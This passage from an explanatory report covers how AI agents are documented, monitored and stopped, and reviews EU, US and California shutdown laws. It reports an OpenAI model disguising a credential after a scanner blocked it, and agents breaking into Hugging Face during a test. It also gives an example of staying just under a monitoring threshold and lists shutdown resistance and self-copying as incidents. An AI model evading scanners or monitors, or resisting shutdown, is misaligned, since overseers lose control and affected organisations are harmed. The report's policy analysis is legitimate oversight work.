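| Safety fields with information | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The average agent has information in 3.5 of the eight safety fields, and all three coding agents are well above that. Claude Code is the only one of the 30 agents with information in every field. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each have information in only one.

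All three coding agents come from large AI companies, which publish more about safety in general, so the comparison can't show whether coding agents are better documented because programmers expect it or because these companies made them. A developer can also document one kind of control and not another. Mobile-Agent's entry describes a fuller trace than the coding agents' entries do, but no stop button.

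The stop entries for the three coding agents are the same sentence, with no link to a source. The sentence leaves out most of what a person would need to know in an emergency, such as which programs and passwords keep working after a stop. Anthropic explains many of these details in its manuals, but a product with a stop button and no explanation could receive the same entry. So 20 agents have a documented way to interrupt them, but that total doesn't show how many developers explain what continues afterwards.

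### No duty to publish

Neither edition examined why companies leave things out. In their e-mail to companies, Staufer and colleagues asked for corrections to the entries but not for explanations of the gaps, and they promised to keep replies confidential. The explanations that follow are therefore inferences from what companies publish and how they behave.

The simplest explanation is that companies don't have to publish this information. Staufer and colleagues suggest that voluntary reporting isn't enough and that structured requirements may be necessary. But the lack of requirements doesn't explain why companies publish less about safety than about capability. Benchmark scores are also voluntary, yet developers have published capability scores for nine of the 30 agents and results from internal safety tests for only five.

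Customers' interests probably explain much of the difference. A benchmark score or a visible stop button helps to sell an agent, which may be why the developers of 20 agents document a stop button. A description of who responds to overnight alerts attracts fewer buyers.

Demand can change, however. CrowdStrike announced its kill switch less than four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and several other security companies now advertise similar products, though no law made them do so. If customers began asking every supplier for a measured time to halt, some developers would probably start publishing one. But the companies customers most need to know about, those with slow or unreliable stops, would have the least reason to publish theirs.

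### Responsibility split between companies

One agent may depend on several companies, none of which can describe the whole procedure for stopping and monitoring it. Staufer and colleagues call this "accountability diffusion", because no single company is clearly responsible.

Suppose a retailer builds a customer-service agent with HubSpot's Breeze, which, according to Staufer and colleagues, supports only OpenAI's models.

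| Company | What it could document | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, which runs the model | When it refuses further requests, and what its own monitors check | Which of the retailer's records the agent can change |
| HubSpot, which supplies the agent builder | How to stop one agent, and what the trace records | Who at the retailer answers an alert at night |
| The retailer, which puts the agent to work | Who may order a stop, and which credentials to revoke | How OpenAI's monitors work |

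The pattern of empty fields fits this explanation. Enterprise platforms, where customers do much of the building, have no information in 66% of their safety fields, compared with 44% for chat agents. Two OpenAI products show a similar contrast, even though the company has the same safety staff for both. OpenAI published a detailed safety report for ChatGPT Agent, which it controls from the model to the user's screen. For AgentKit, a set of tools customers use to build their own agents, it offers optional guardrails but little information about built-in protections.

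But this can't be the whole explanation. Moonshot AI builds both its agent and the model inside it, yet only one safety field for the agent contains any information. Perplexity controls the browser its Comet agent works in, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety tests specific to Comet.

Microsoft's customers build their own agents and decide what those agents do, but Microsoft still documents how to disable the agents and warns about the gaps in each method. When responsibility is split this way, no one company can write the whole procedure, but each can describe the part it controls.

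### Certificates in place of procedures

Many companies that sell software to other businesses obtain certificates and audit reports to show that they take security seriously. A SOC 2 report gives an independent auditor's assessment of a service company's controls, mainly over security and customers' data. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Of the 30 agents, 25 have documented compliance with standards like these, but only five have published results from internal safety tests.

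HubSpot's publications are typical of this approach. Staufer and colleagues report that the company cites SOC 2 and two sets of privacy rules, and that a security firm tried to break into Breeze on its behalf. HubSpot doesn't publish the method or results of that test. The "Security Controls" section of HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* page lists a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and two documents from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. These references don't tell customers how to stop an agent that is misbehaving.

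Certificates may satisfy a buyer whose purchasing checklist includes SOC 2 but not time to halt. However, there is little sign that companies with certificates publish less about safety as a result. Claude Code, whose entry lists six standards and certificates, also has the fullest safety information. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, only Z.ai's documents compliance with standards, and it is also the only one with a published safety framework. Agents without certificates seem to have less safety documentation, when they should have more if certificates were replacing it, but five agents are too few to establish a pattern.

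Business customers may also learn more in private. Companies normally share full SOC 2 reports only with customers and others who agree to keep them confidential, and a supplier may explain its emergency procedures in the same way. The Index can't include these private disclosures, and they don't help outsiders such as Hugging Face.

### Products that change faster than their manuals

Agents change so quickly that an accurate manual can be out of date within weeks. Claude Code's default permission mode, for example, changed on some plans between September and November 2026.

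Gemini CLI changed even more. According to *The Gemini CLI Shutdown and the Open-Source Trust Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026), Google announced on 19 May 2026 that the product would stop serving free users and individual paying users on 18 June, giving them 30 days to move to another product. For those users, the Index's entry became obsolete less than six months after the date it describes.

Documentation also matters more for the replacement, Antigravity CLI. Programmers could read Gemini CLI's open code to see what its stop command ended, but Vaughan points out that Antigravity CLI's code is closed. Unless Google documents how stopping works, users can find out only by testing it.

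Rapid change is a poor explanation for missing manuals, though it explains outdated ones well. Claude Code changes constantly, yet Anthropic documents it more fully than most companies document their agents, which suggests that speed is not the main obstacle. Some facts also change slowly, such as whether customers can stop a single agent. A company could publish that without describing every menu, and could date the statement so that readers know how old it is.

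### Fear of liability

A company may worry that anything it publishes about safety could be used against it in court. If it promises to halt an agent within two minutes and takes 20, the people affected can cite the promise. A general statement that users can stop the agent at any time creates less legal risk, and publishing nothing may seem safer still.

Publishing nothing also carries legal risks. Someone harmed by an agent might argue that the developer should have warned customers that stopping the agent could leave programs running. A careful lawyer could therefore recommend disclosing the limits of a stop without promising how fast it will work.

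The Index offers only weak evidence on whether fear of lawsuits is the main reason for developers' silence. Staufer and colleagues found the most consistent and extensive safety reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. These companies have the most money to lose, so they would probably say the least if fear of lawsuits were the main reason. But they also have more staff to write reports and face more questions from governments and journalists, which could outweigh their lawyers' caution.

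OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack also suggests that legal risk doesn't always prevent disclosure. It describes missed warnings and a delay in stopping the attack, which would help someone suing the company. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI had less to gain from silence than a company whose incident nobody has noticed.

### Procedures that don't exist

Some companies may publish no procedure because they don't have one. The strongest evidence comes from companies that later announced they were building what had been missing. OpenAI overhauled its response system only after the Hugging Face attack, as Axios reported, and its engineers were still developing automated shutdown around the start of September 2026. Automated shutdown was therefore unfinished that spring, so a lack of published details about it then need not have been a sign of secrecy.

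If a leading developer lacked part of its procedure, smaller ones probably lack parts of theirs too. Judging by the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, many companies that use agents are no better prepared. A company that only logs unwanted actions has little to write in a stop procedure.

The design of some agents gives users little control during a task, which better documentation wouldn't change. Staufer and colleagues report that users of Perplexity's Comet and of Browser Use's agent can't easily intervene or redirect the agent between sending a request and receiving the result. They found the same in five of the 30 agents overall.

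An empty field doesn't always mean that a developer has no procedure, though. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may have internal safety documents that outsiders can't find. Evidence from OpenAI supports this. The company was already monitoring its employees' coding agents before July 2026, and much of what the public knows about that monitoring comes from reports the company published after something went wrong.

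A future edition of the Index could separate these cases by asking each company whether it has a confidential written stop procedure, an unwritten one, or none. Some companies wouldn't answer, and others might exaggerate. Researchers could check answers about user controls by testing the products. To check answers about procedures that a developer's own staff follow, they would need evidence such as a dated record of a drill.

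### The case for confidentiality

The developers' best argument for publishing little is that details of a monitor can help someone avoid it. Suppose a monitor raises an alert when an agent reads more than 100 customer records a minute. An attacker who knows the limit can set a script to read 99 a minute and copy 142,560 records in a day without triggering the alert. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to guess, and a wrong guess may trigger it. Knowing which systems aren't monitored would also help an attacker avoid detection.

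Published details of monitoring could help the agent itself as well as an attacker, because an agent can search the web and its model may have learned from public documents. The OpenAI model that disguised a credential did so only after a scanner had blocked its first attempt. If the scanner's exact rules had been public, the model might have got past it on that first attempt.

This argument applies to thresholds and gaps in coverage, but not to the existence of a stop. If HubSpot said whether its customers can stop a single running agent, an attacker would learn almost nothing, because anyone with a customer account can check. The same is true of the facts customers need most, such as whether a stop ends background programs and revokes credentials. Cryptographers have followed a similar rule since the nineteenth century. They design systems to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything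 except the key. A detection threshold is like the key, so a company can keep it secret and still explain the rest of the system.

Leading developers have disclosed more than this. OpenAI has said how long its staff have to rule out a false alarm. Anthropic has published how many actions auto mode blocks before it turns to the user, and the share of dangerous actions its classifier missed in testing. Both companies seem to have decided that the benefits of publishing outweighed the help to attackers. Their choice doesn't prove the disclosures were harmless, because neither company could easily tell whether an attacker had used the information.

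Staufer and colleagues faced a similar choice, because a list of agents with poor safety information could lead attackers to weak targets. They published it because everything in the Index was already public and they judged that openness would do more good than harm. That reasoning is weaker for a developer, whose thresholds and unfixed faults aren't public.

A company's reasons for confidentiality are hardest to judge when its system for stopping agents works badly. If a company needs an hour to halt its agents, publishing that fact could help an attacker but would also embarrass the company, and an outsider can't tell which concern is keeping it silent. One solution is to let an independent examiner see the confidential details, watch a drill and publish a short result. Customers would learn whether the company stopped its agents within a stated time limit, and the monitoring thresholds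 would remain secret.

More disclosure could also produce more empty statements. Casper and colleagues didn't score developers, partly because they worried that developers would "game" an index by publishing just enough to fill its fields. A sentence saying that users can stop an agent at any time would fill a field without helping anyone in an emergency. It would be more useful to publish claims that customers can test, such as which programs keep running after a stop, how long the slowest agent took to halt in the last drill, and when that drill took place.

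## What laws and standards require

In early December 2026, no EU or US federal law in force specifically required the developer of an ordinary coding agent to show that people could stop it. The EU had adopted such a rule for some uses of AI but postponed it. Members of Congress and California's governor had proposed others.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What must be stoppable or recorded | Who sees the documents | Status in early December 2026 |
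|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | A stop function and automatic logs | Deployers, authorities and, for many uses, the public | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Serious safety incidents; no stop function | The public sees safety frameworks; the state receives incident reports | In force |
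| H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies | Inference, users' access and the whole system | The Department of Homeland Security | Bill in the US House |
| California's November proposals | Large AI developers | Models, in an emergency | State regulators | Recommendations |
| NIST, ISO/IEC and Singapore frameworks | Nobody, unless a contract requires them | Varies | The organisation and any auditor it hires | Voluntary |

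### The EU's stop button

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to let a human overseer interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

The EU AI Act's requirement that a system be able to halt in a "safe state" could be demanding. An agent is hardly in a safe state if it has stopped producing text but left a script running that copies customer records, or if it has stopped halfway through a database migration. But the Act doesn't define the term or set a maximum time to halt. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail, and their delays were one reason the EU postponed the rules.

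Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. For most systems, the article doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so a provider might comply with a log that omits which credential the agent used. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

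Authorities can demand the logs and the technical documentation. Providers give deployers instructions that cover human oversight, and for many high-risk uses they must also publish those instructions in an EU database. Providers register systems for critical infrastructure with national authorities instead.

#### When a coding agent is high-risk

Whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends mainly on its intended purpose. The Act lists uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit and the safety of critical infrastructure, and writing software isn't among them. An agent that fixes a company's billing tests is therefore not high-risk. If the agent writes a program that ranks job applicants, the program may be high-risk even though the agent isn't.

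A coding agent can become high-risk if someone gives it a listed job. If a water company used a general coding agent to adjust the safety controls of its pumps while they were running, the agent would probably count as high-risk, and the company could take on the provider's duties because it changed the agent's purpose. An agent can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device.

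The duties for the listed uses start on 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force six days before that and postponed them. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, which might happen quickly for a coding agent.

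Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to request that a developer restrict or withdraw such a model, and to fine one that refuses. This power covers what companies may sell and wasn't designed to stop an agent within minutes.

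### What H.R. 9917 would require

The most detailed proposal in the United States is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, to issue binding rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

The rules would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. A company would be covered if it ran such a system or a product that incorporates one, offered it to others through an online or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would update these definitions every year.

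Larkfield, the invented company with 40 agents, wouldn't be covered because it uses agents but doesn't offer them to anyone. A developer that only publishes a model for others to download might also fall outside the definition, depending on what counts as a "similar mechanism" to a hosted service.

Each covered company would have to be able to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
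- shut the system down.

When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures that match the severity and urgency of a risk. These include slowing inference, limiting computing power, disabling one capability, and switching dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Covered incidents include interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitor, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include loss of control, where a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, even if it causes no damage.

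The Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model and its activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then verify this independently, for example through an audit or inspection. A good stop drill includes a similar check, but this one would happen only after a real emergency order.

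The bill would impose penalties of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of its emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company just above the revenue threshold would owe a year's qualifying revenue after 25 days. The bill excuses minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

### Whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach

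The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach, among other problems. However, the copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its drafters are unlikely to have had the breach in mind.

The definition of an incident covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI could argue that the break-in doesn't count as an incident.

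The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents on another company's servers had left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court could accept either reading. The court would also have to decide whether the bill covered the unreleased research model that most of the agents ran on.

The bill probably wouldn't have shortened the breach even if it had applied. The attack was over before OpenAI noticed it, and the bill doesn't require companies to monitor their agents. A report would have been due around 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI announced its involvement. That report would have gone to the Department of Homeland Security, and the bill doesn't require companies to warn an outside organisation whose systems their agents have broken into.

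Congress could fix the first problem by limiting the exclusion to tests that affect only the developer's own systems. The EU AI Act has a similar gap, because it generally covers testing before release only if it takes place in real-world conditions. California's SB 53 may have one too. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that officials were considering expanding the state's definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control cases such as the Hugging Face attack.

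### Programs running elsewhere

The four capabilities in H.R. 9917 mostly control the service a developer provides. If the developer stopped inference, the copying script in the earlier cloud example would keep running.

The fourth capability, shutting down the technology, could apply more broadly. The bill's definition of an AI system includes software that operates autonomously by using AI, so it may cover the harness as well as the model. An ordinary copying script doesn't use AI once it is running, so it probably isn't part of the system. A developer could therefore fully obey an emergency order and pass the audit while the script kept running.

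A developer often can't end a script that its agent started on a customer's machine, because only the customer or its cloud provider controls that machine. Rules could require developers to give customers a list of the programs their agents started and the credentials those agents used. That would be more useful than an order to shut down programs the developer can't reach.

California's November report goes further than the bill on this point. According to the Jordanian news site Khaberni's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, it recommends that developers work with cloud providers to prepare shutdown protocols that cover disabling autonomous agents and halting training. The report also acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

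### What would stay out of public view

H.R. 9917 wouldn't require companies to publish how they stop their systems, and any non-public information they submitted under the bill would be exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws. So even if every covered company complied, the empty fields in the AI Agent Index about how agents are stopped could remain empty.

The public would learn a little in other ways. Within 180 days, CISA would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but these would describe good practice in general. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on every emergency order, but the bill doesn't require those reports to be made public.

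California's SB 53, passed in 2025, takes a more useful approach to disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but exempts incident reports from public records requests. A shutdown law could similarly make some parts of stop procedures public and keep others confidential, as Larkfield did with its own.

### The Senate bill and other federal proposals

Senator John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. On 16 September 2026, he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that one senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul objected, so the attempt failed without the Senate voting the bill down.

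Kennedy's bill would let the companies decide whether to use the switch, whereas H.R. 9917 would also let the government order a shutdown. Neither bill had become law by early December. Both will expire if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027.

Two other House proposals would cover some of what H.R. 9917 leaves out. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because the Act applies to development, it is better suited to dealing with dangerous tests. The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced in September, would have NIST write guidelines on how organisations should find, track and control their agents. These guidelines would cover companies that use agents as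 well as those that build them.

In September, US senators were negotiating a measure that would require AI developers to take reasonable precautions against harm. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), it could also block states from enforcing some of their own AI laws, which might include a future California shutdown power. President Trump had suggested he wouldn't sign new AI rules.

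### California's order and what followed

On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on AI safety that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The order didn't require companies to build a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*), though many headlines called it a kill switch order. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly.

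The resulting report recommends requiring developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Independent organisations would regularly test the shutdown procedures, including by checking whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

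Companies would have 48 hours to report most critical safety incidents, instead of the current 15 days, and 24 hours to report imminent catastrophic risks, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). A shorter deadline would help only after a company had noticed the incident.

None of this was law at the start of December. Newsom wanted legislators to act before he left office, but Chris Micheli, an expert on the state legislature, thought a special session in early December was unlikely (KALW, *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session*, 2026). The new legislature was due to meet briefly on 7 December, then break until 4 January, the day Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office.

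Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue another executive order the following week to help agencies prepare (CalMatters, *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*, 2026). Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

Developers can also face lawsuits under existing law after an incident. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by failing to use proper safeguards and monitoring. A successful suit could push developers to improve both before any shutdown law passes.

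### Shutting down what other people depend on

A government that orders a developer to shut down a model also stops every service built on it. Paul raised a version of this objection when he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Most wouldn't have to under H.R. 9917, because their software companies earn too little from AI to be covered. But if it depended on a covered model, an order to shut down that model could still disable the software.

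H.R. 9917 partly addresses the harm that shutting down a model could do to hospitals and similar customers. The government could order a company to suspend a single account, and the rules could require a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version helps only if it works with the customer's software and doesn't have the same fault. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the bill doesn't repeat this requirement for emergency orders, which only have to be proportionate. Requiring these customers to test a fallback beforehand would do more to prevent harm.

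Some critics doubt that a general kill switch is possible. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal one would be like trying to shut down the internet globally. This is a good argument against promising that one switch can stop every agent, but a weaker one against H.R. 9917, which would require each company to control its own system.

### Misuse of the power to order a shutdown

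An official could also use a shutdown power to punish a company the government dislikes, or to help a competitor. The risk depends on how easily the government can establish that an incident occurred. Under H.R. 9917, a system acting against its operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context" may already count as a loss of control. AI models make such mistakes often enough that an official looking for a reason to order a shutdown could probably find one.

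The table compares the limits in H.R. 9917 with those proposed in California's report. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News) and *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena) describe the California limits.

| | H.R. 9917 | California's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for an order | A covered incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of loss of control, and a developer that can't or won't contain it |
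| Limit on the order | Proportionate to the incident | Least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| Challenge | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, or to a federal appeals court within 60 days | Court review, with the option of a temporary injunction |
| Effect while the challenge continues | The petition doesn't suspend the order | The order stays in force unless a court suspends it |
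| End of the order | Not specified | When the imminent danger has passed |

California's limits are better than those in H.R. 9917. Under that bill, the same Secretary who issued an order would decide the company's first appeal, and the appeal would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. Meanwhile, a company that refused to comply could face fines of up to $20 million a day. Congress could reduce the risk of misuse by making each order expire after a few days unless a court extended it. The government could still act quickly in an emergency.

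Kennedy proposes leaving the shutdown switch with companies, which would keep the government from misusing it. But then only the company could order a shutdown, and it might wait too long because it would lose revenue.

The government can intervene even without a dedicated shutdown law. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models. A dedicated law could at least set clear grounds for a shutdown and provide quick access to the courts.

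### Voluntary standards

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, comes closest to recommending a stop procedure. It advises organisations to have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that don't perform as intended, and to decide who is responsible for using them. It also recommends monitoring systems after release and planning how to respond to incidents.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Its controls include monitoring systems in operation, keeping event logs and planning how to tell users about incidents. Auditors can certify a company against it, but the certificate covers how the company manages AI, not whether a particular agent can be stopped.

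Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends limiting which tools and systems an agent can reach, giving each agent an identity, requiring human approval at important points and monitoring agents after release. It also advises organisations to plan how to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

All three are voluntary, but a customer can make them binding by writing them into a contract. None sets a maximum time for stopping an agent, so a customer who needs one to stop within two minutes would have to add that limit and a drill to test it.
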